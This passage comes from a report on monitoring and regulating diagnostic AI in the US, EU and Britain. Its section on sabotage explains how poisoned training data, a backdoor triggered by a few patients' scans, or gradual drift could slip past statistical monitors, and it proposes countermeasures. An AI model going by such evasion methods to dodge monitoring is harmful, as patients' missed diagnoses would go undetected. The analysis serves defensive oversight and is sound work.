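| Rereading 1,000 random negatives | About 0.5 of 9 | Weeks | Nearly all the scans are from healthy people |
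| Linking scans to a cancer registry | Up to 9 of 9 | Often years later | Covers only diseases that registries record |
| Comparing with a second model | About 6 of 9 | Days | The models may share a blind spot |
| Pooling reports from 50 hospitals | About 90 of 450 | First signs within a year | Can hide a local fault |

Of these methods, only random rereading gives an unbiased estimate of the false omission rate soon after the scans. But when the disease is this rare, 1,000 rereadings would turn up between one and two misses of any kind, compared with about one before the failure, so the method is better suited to common diseases.

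Many missed cancers are later diagnosed at another hospital. Hospitals can find these cases by linking patient records to a cancer registry, but this won't help them find missed cases of pneumonia.

The figure for the second model assumes that it finds 70% of the rare form and flags 10% of healthy people. Staff would then have to reread the roughly 1,800 scans a year on which the models disagreed. That is a lot of work, but those scans would contain several times as many misses as a random sample of the same size. If the second model, like the first, found only 10% of the rare form, it would reveal about one of the nine missed cases.

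The FDA is funding Cognita Imaging to develop a "jury" of language models that will evaluate AI-written reports across 1 million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). Language models often make the same mistakes, so a unanimous jury may be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

For a named rare disease, a hospital's best plan is probably to keep repeating the archive search described under clinical validation, add patients from cancer registries, and pool the results with other hospitals.

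### Whether sabotage would show up

Monitoring after deployment might detect a large attack. If someone corrupted the training data for a model update so that the model missed pneumonia in women, the share of women it flagged would fall after the update, and a chart for women alone could show the drop.

An attack on only a few patients would not show up in these statistics. Suppose an attacker alters the scans of all ten patients a year who have the rare form. A sample of 500 scans would contain one of the altered scans about a fifth of the time, and no comparison of distributions can detect one altered scan among 500. The number of flags would change as little as in the accidental failure. A backdoor that only a few patients' scans trigger is just as hard to detect.

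A monitor that examines each image separately is more likely to catch a visible patch, which may make the image look unusual, than an erased tumour, which makes a scan look more like an ordinary healthy one. If the monitor flagged scans as often as it did in the NHS study, staff at the example hospital would have about 1,700 flagged scans to check each year.

An attacker could also make a larger change gradually. Kore and colleagues compared each month's X-rays with those from shortly before, which avoids alarms about old, harmless changes. But a drift that stays small from one comparison to the next may never trigger an alarm, even if it becomes large over two years. Comparing against a fixed reference period would catch more of this drift, but it would also raise more alarms about new scanners and ordinary changes in patients.

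Two simpler checks cover some of what the statistics miss. If a hospital runs the same archived cases, including some with the rare form, through the live model every week, it will notice when an update or a changed threshold makes the model miss them. Digital signatures reveal scans that were altered after capture. Neither check reveals a backdoor triggered by something already in the scene when the scanner took the image, so the hospital would still depend on someone eventually recognising the missed disease.

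### What hospitals do now

It is unclear how many hospitals monitor their diagnostic AI systematically. Luis and colleagues describe current practice as mostly manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. They name a few organisations that do more. The Mayo Clinic, for example, has daily, weekly and annual checks, and Stanford and the European diagnostics company Unilabs have their own schemes.

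Smaller hospitals may find this hard to copy. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked the FDA in December 2025 to concentrate on higher-risk devices. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, the association cited a lack of infrastructure and resources, particularly in rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients. A shared monitoring service might reduce the cost, and it would also give small hospitals the case numbers they lack.

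Incident reports are cheaper, but they depend on someone noticing an incident. In a survey by ECRI, 31% of 124 respondents had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The uncertainty is worrying because most respondents worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance. But the AI tools they encountered most often were for writing up consultations, so the survey provides little evidence about missed diagnoses.

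The FDA's incident database, MAUDE, collects reports of adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that a change in the patients a model serves doesn't count as one. A hospital that notices such a change before anyone is harmed therefore can't report it there to warn others.

A new American project might provide some of the missing data. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI announced on 18 November 2026 that the FDA had contracted the organisation to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that he was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on 3 December.

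Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent reports, and that recruitment will run until March 2027. If that is right, the results are unlikely before 2028.

How well the project can detect misses will depend on which data the hospitals collect. Scores and images would reveal scanner problems quickly. To find a neglected subtype, the project would also need patients' later diagnoses, and 12 months is short for cancers that take two years to surface.

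### Who can switch the model off

An alarm protects patients only if somebody can act on it. Schabacker urges hospitals to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they buy a device. Hospitals have at least three decisions to assign: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a department, and declaring it safe to restart. Health Data Management suggests testing the plan with drills.

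Finding the cause of an alarm can take a while, because it requires the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes. Someone has to decide what happens to patients in the meantime. If the manufacturer decides, its commercial interests may delay the decision. If any doctor can suspend the model for everyone, harmless alarms may cause repeated shutdowns.

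Suspending a model can be less safe than keeping it in use. In the earlier example, doctors using the model found more patients overall than doctors alone, but fewer with the rare form. Among the hospital's 200 patients a year, doctors working without the model would find two or three more with the rare form but miss about 48 more with the common form.

A better response to that failure would be to keep using the model's positive results but stop relying on its negative ones. Doctors would read each scan before seeing the AI's answer, and nobody would treat a "normal" result as a reason to look less carefully. This would take more staff time, which the hospital may have bought the model to save. If the hospital has no spare radiologists, it needs to decide in advance which other work will wait.

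## Regulatory review in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Unlike a hospital, a regulator can address a systematic miss by keeping a product off the market or making the manufacturer hand over its test results. The table compares the rules in three jurisdictions.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Usually similarity to an earlier device, supported by performance tests | A clinical evaluation, which a private certifier usually checks | Similar to the EU's older rules, so some makers certify their own software |
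| Results by subtype and patient group | Radiology rules ask for enough cases from important groups | AI Act asks for results by group "when appropriate" | No specific duty |
| Resistance to manipulation | Security plan for connected devices; advice on AI attacks is still a draft | AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples | General safety and security duties |
| Monitoring and changes | Incident reports; new clearance for significant changes, unless the FDA approved a plan for them | Incident and trend reports; certifier reviews substantial changes | Incident and trend reports; an official commission has proposed continuous monitoring |

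### American clearance by similarity

Most diagnostic software reaches the American market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. A device with no predicate gets a fuller review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is stricter still.

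Comparing averages can hide a systematic miss. Suppose the predicate finds 88% of patients with each form of the disease in the running example. The failing model finds 87.9% of patients overall, so the two look equivalent, but it finds only five of the 50 patients with the rare form, while the predicate finds 44. If the predicate also misses the rare form, even comparing the results for each form separately would not reveal the problem.

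The FDA's 510(k) review can catch problems in applications for radiology software. In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four kinds of radiology software from 510(k) under certain conditions, such as monitoring after sale. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had looked back at every clearance over several years for one type of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, partly because of weak performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers had already won clearance for similar software.

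That is good evidence that reviewers find problems experienced companies overlook, although it covers only one product type, which the FDA itself selected. Review also isn't necessarily slow. According to the FDA's database, the agency cleared one of Harrison.ai's own triage products in March 2026, about three months after receiving the application.

The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice any change in the software that affected safety. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. The reader experiments support the agency's view, since specialists missed more cancers after a false "normal" result.

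### What clearance doesn't show

Lunde searched trial registers and medical journals for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

Defenders of the system can reply that the FDA judges only whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use. A triage tool's stated use is to move suspicious scans up a worklist, and a test on stored scans can show that it does so. Whether patients live longer as a result also depends on staffing and treatment, which the manufacturer doesn't control. The Swedish breast screening trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare two ways of reading mammograms, and nobody could run 1,357 trials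 of that size.

This reply is mostly right, and even a large trial can miss a rare subtype. But the argument holds only if buyers understand how narrow the question was. Lunde reports that other countries often treat FDA clearance as a gateway, including poorer countries that deploy the software without testing it on their own patients. He also found few subgroup analyses in the studies behind these devices, which is a bigger concern for systematic misses than the shortage of trials.

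American regulations require manufacturers of several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, to provide results for subgroups. The test data must contain enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each.

This rule could catch the failure in the running example if someone had labelled the rare form, since even a few such patients would give a reviewer good reason to hold the application. Without the label, the reviewer would see only the average performance, which looks acceptable.

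Outsiders usually can't tell how thoroughly a manufacturer examined patient subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. The confidential applications may contain more, but a hospital choosing a product sees only the summary and whatever the manufacturer agrees to share.

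Recalls reveal some of the faults that reviewers missed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common reason, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. However, manufacturers recall products only for faults that someone has noticed, and a missed subtype can go unnoticed if nobody checks for it. The absence of a recall is therefore weak evidence that a product has no blind spot.

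### Security and updates under American law

Since 2023, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the software's components. In its final guidance on device cybersecurity, issued in February 2026, the agency describes the evidence it expects, including an analysis of likely threats and the results of security tests.

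These precautions can make it harder to alter scans or replace a model with a corrupted copy. They offer less protection against false labels, which may enter the training data long before anyone builds the device. A list of software components might name the base model but wouldn't reveal a backdoor in that model.

The FDA gives its advice on AI-specific attacks in a broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers the whole life of a product and names data poisoning and attempts to evade a model among the threats. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists bias, data quality and the management of changes among the guidance's other main subjects.

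In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked this document "Not for implementation". The agency had put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September, a list of guidance it will publish "as resources permit" (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the priorities for the new fiscal year.

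Manufacturers want changes before the draft becomes final. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they object that it was written for complex AI and doesn't suit simpler products. Even the final version's recommendations wouldn't be binding, although a manufacturer that ignored them would presumably have to justify its own approach.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared model needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already approved. The plan sets out what the manufacturer may change, how it will test the new version and what results that version must achieve. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and it pointed Harrison.ai towards them when it refused the exemption.

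How well such a plan works depends on the tests it requires. If it allows any update that lowers overall sensitivity by no more than five points, the manufacturer could release one that destroys the model's ability to recognise the rare form, because that lowers overall sensitivity by only about four points. If the plan also required the new version to find at least five of ten archived rare-form cases, it would almost certainly block this update. The FDA could ask for such a test whenever a disease has known subtypes, and it would cost the manufacturer very little.

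### Reports after an American product is on sale

American manufacturers must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths and injuries too.

These duties work better for a pump that stops than for a model that misses a tumour. If the label gives a sensitivity of 92%, the product is expected to miss 8% of patients who have the condition, so any single miss is consistent with normal performance. In the running example, the model misses nine rare-form cases a year and the hospital learns of about two of them, often at different times and through different doctors. Each doctor could reasonably decide there was nothing to report.

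If the failure began with a scanner update, the manufacturer's product wouldn't have changed. There would be no product update to trigger a review, and the change control plan wouldn't apply.

In late 2025, the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use and received more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers opposed a universal duty to monitor. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. The Scottish screening study is a strong counterexample, because its breast cancer AI was locked, yet recall rates jumped after an update to the mammography machines.

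AdvaMed, another industry group, argued more convincingly that quality rules already require manufacturers to follow up on their products, and that duplicate requirements could harm both patients and innovation. The concern about duplication is fair, but it doesn't establish that the existing checks detect missed disease.

Hospitals and surgeons agreed that AI needs monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box" and asked for monitoring that ranges from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. Patients wanted the results to be public and wanted notice when a model changes.

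Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can detect patterns of missed diagnoses alone. A manufacturer can compare data from many hospitals but usually doesn't learn which patients later turned out to be ill. A hospital can learn this, but it has too few patients with a rare subtype to see a pattern. A rule that made manufacturers responsible for this monitoring would therefore also have to give them access to later diagnoses, with suitable privacy protection. The FDA's contract with ECRI may show whether hospitals can supply such data at reasonable cost.

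### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

The FDA has not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. But it has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to generative AI products from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate these products. The agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Rules could take some time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's first discussion paper on medical AI came out in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

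The paper proposes rating each function on two scales: how far it goes from giving information to acting without human involvement, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA doubts that its usual tests will work for generative models, because their inputs and outputs are too varied to test a representative sample. It therefore suggests assessing competence, somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, by combining benchmark tests with confirmation in the clinic. Axios first reported the idea in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

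A test on a sample of diseases is weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor, unless the examiner deliberately includes the rare and faint forms. An examiner can ask a doctor about a few dozen diseases because a doctor who knows those well has usually studied the others too. A model can do well on every disease in a test and still fail on one subtype, because it learned a shortcut or its training data had a gap.

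More worryingly, the FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer promised thorough monitoring afterwards. This might work for false alarms, which soon come to light, but it is poorly suited to missed disease. In the example of 50 hospitals, the model missed hundreds of patients before pooled reports could reveal the failure, whereas ten archived scans would very probably have exposed it before sale.

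The agency is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participating company provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, using an AI voice.

The paper also discusses base models that many products share. Their developers could file confidential information with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their applications. If someone later found a backdoor or blind spot in a base model, these files could help the agency identify the affected products. But filing would be voluntary, and a hospital that bought two products as a check on each other still might not know that both used the same base model.

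More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, asked for oversight proportionate to risk. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* summarises the AMA's general policy on AI in health care, which also calls for safety and effectiveness data that others can audit, and for doctors to direct the use of such tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the makers to be responsible because the makers are best placed to evaluate their products.

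Business groups mostly worry about unclear categories. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design products around those boundaries. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of competence, and wants the FDA to weigh both the error of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily and that of failing to send those who need one.

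The Chamber is right about testing specific tasks, since a result for one task is easier to break down by disease. But the two errors should be reported separately, because a combined score could improve through fewer unnecessary visits even while the model missed more sick people.

### European device law

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most diagnostic software. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and national authorities supervise it. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis is in at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

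The manufacturer has to evaluate clinical data and show that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. It can use data from an equivalent device if it demonstrates the equivalence in technical and clinical detail. The regulation doesn't require a separate sensitivity figure for each known subtype. Whether the evaluation reveals the failure in the running example depends on what the manufacturer chose to analyse and what the notified body asked. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III devices and implants, so outside researchers often can't check the manufacturer's analysis.

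The EU's reporting rules are better suited to systematic misses than the American ones. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if the patient died. They must also watch for and report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or known side effects that could change the balance of benefit and risk. If 50 hospitals used the same failing model, a manufacturer that counted the missed diagnoses those hospitals eventually discovered would see an increase far larger than chance would explain.

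Manufacturers depend on hospitals to tell them about missed diagnoses, which hospitals often discover years later. A manufacturer might also argue that each miss falls within the error rate it declared. It would help if notified bodies required manufacturers to state in advance how many misses, and of which subtypes, would count as a trend.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's certificate. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, corrupted pre-trained components and adversarial examples. No other law in the three jurisdictions describes these attacks as directly.

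For products that continue to learn in use, Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. The hospital whose records label patients as healthy when the rare form of their condition was missed has this problem. However, most current products are locked, meaning they do not learn in use, and a manufacturer could create the same loop by training a new locked version on those records.

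Other articles of the Act deal with accidental failures. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and the instructions must give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". This wording fits groups defined by age or sex better than patients with an unrecognised form of a disease. The Act also names automation bias and requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias, given how often experienced radiologists followed wrong advice.

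The phrase "where appropriate" leaves a lot to technical standards and the judgement of notified bodies. A certificate could mean that testers tried perturbed images, corrupted labels and false notes in records, or merely that the manufacturer described its access controls. A buyer would still need to ask which attacks the testers tried.

It is also uncertain how far Article 15 will apply to medical devices. Under the 2024 text, it would apply to them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the date to the readiness of technical standards, with 2 August 2028 as the latest possible start. In December 2025, it proposed a more important change as part of a revision of device law, which would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of Section A products must comply with Article 15 directly, but for Section B products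 the EU has to write comparable requirements into the law on each product type.

The Commission wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. That is reasonable if medical device law adopts the provisions on poisoning and adversarial examples. Otherwise, the clearest legal duty to defend diagnostic AI against manipulation would no longer apply to the products for which it matters most.

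When a manufacturer changes a model substantially, the notified body has to review the change. Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned and the notified body assessed at the outset. This resembles the American change control plan and has the same weakness, since an updated model could pass a test of average accuracy but no longer detect a rare form of a disease.

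### Britain's present rules and the National Commission

British device law still follows older European rules, under which some diagnostic software falls into the lowest risk class. Manufacturers certify their own products in that class. Britain also accepts many devices with European certificates, so a device with a weakness that a notified body missed can reach British patients without a second review.

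Rules on monitoring are more up to date. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have needed a plan for following up each product, and they must report serious incidents and worrying trends to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). As in the EU, this monitoring could reveal the failure in the running example if enough hospitals linked later diagnoses to earlier scans.

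Since 2024, the MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with the makers of a few products to find where existing rules don't fit. The scheme can improve future tests, but it covers too few products to act as a general check, and taking part isn't approval.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include continuous monitoring of AI devices while they are in use, a public source of safety information that covers adverse incidents, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, in which a new model would start under close supervision and gain wider permission as evidence accumulated.

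Staged authorisation could catch the failure in the running example even if nobody had labelled the rare form. Five hospitals like the one described earlier would see 1,000 patients with the disease in a year, 50 of them with the rare form. The model would miss 76 common cases and 45 rare ones. If radiologists read every scan before seeing the AI's answer, found 70% of each form and made errors independently of the model, they would find about 53 of the common cases it missed and 32 of the rare ones. More than a third of the model's known misses would look alike, and anyone reviewing them would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

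If radiologists saw the AI's "normal" result first and found only 40% of the cases it missed, they would identify 18 of the 45 rare cases instead of 32. A one-month supervised stage would reveal two or three cases. The MHRA would therefore need to specify how doctors read the scans, how many patients with the disease the supervised stage must include, and who reviews disagreements between the doctors and the AI.

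None of the main recommendations deals directly with deliberate manipulation. Supervision would probably expose a model that someone had trained to miss a whole patient group, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial period.

Research for the Commission involved workshops with 78 members of the public. One of the resulting principles was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group, which is a much stricter standard than average benefit. In the earlier example, doctors who used the failing model found more patients overall but fewer with the rare form. A regulator that looked at the total would approve the product, but under the public's principle it would first require a remedy for the rare form, such as an independent reading of scans the model called normal.

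Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, particularly welcomed the support for monitoring and urged the government to act without delay. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, thought success would depend on whether the NHS had the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The NHS has an advantage in monitoring because one national system could combine results from the many trusts that use the same product, provided it kept enough detail to spot a failure at one hospital. The government had not formally responded when the Commission published its recommendations, so they remain proposals.

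### Software outside the device rules

All three jurisdictions define a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. Software sold to find lung cancer on X-rays is therefore a device, while a general chatbot usually isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's authority.

American law also excludes some software that advises doctors, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Minnesota Medical Association (2026) warns that no national policy governs such tools. The exclusion assumes that doctors will actually check the reasons, which they are less likely to do when they are busy or the software is usually right.

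Some products that hospitals depend on have had little or no outside review. The first version of Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, and university researchers, not a regulator, exposed its low sensitivity. FDA review might not have prevented this, but it would have required Epic to submit its test results and its definition of sepsis to a regulator that could reject them.

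Another regulatory gap concerns models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for those built in academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. EU law already lets hospitals make devices for their own use if they meet certain conditions, including that no suitable product is on the market.

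The AI Act covers general-purpose models directly. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and test them against attacks, but need not measure how often a model fails to recognise a particular disease. In October 2026, a US senator published draft legislation that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

If a general chatbot had the fault in the running example, no step in any of the three systems would be designed to catch it. The developer wouldn't have to test the chatbot on patients with the disease, and no hospital would keep a record of its advice. Doctors could catch some of its errors, but not all, because a person whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured may not make an appointment. Medical Economics describes patients who do come in and bring a chatbot's interpretation of their symptoms or laboratory results, which the doctor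 can then correct.
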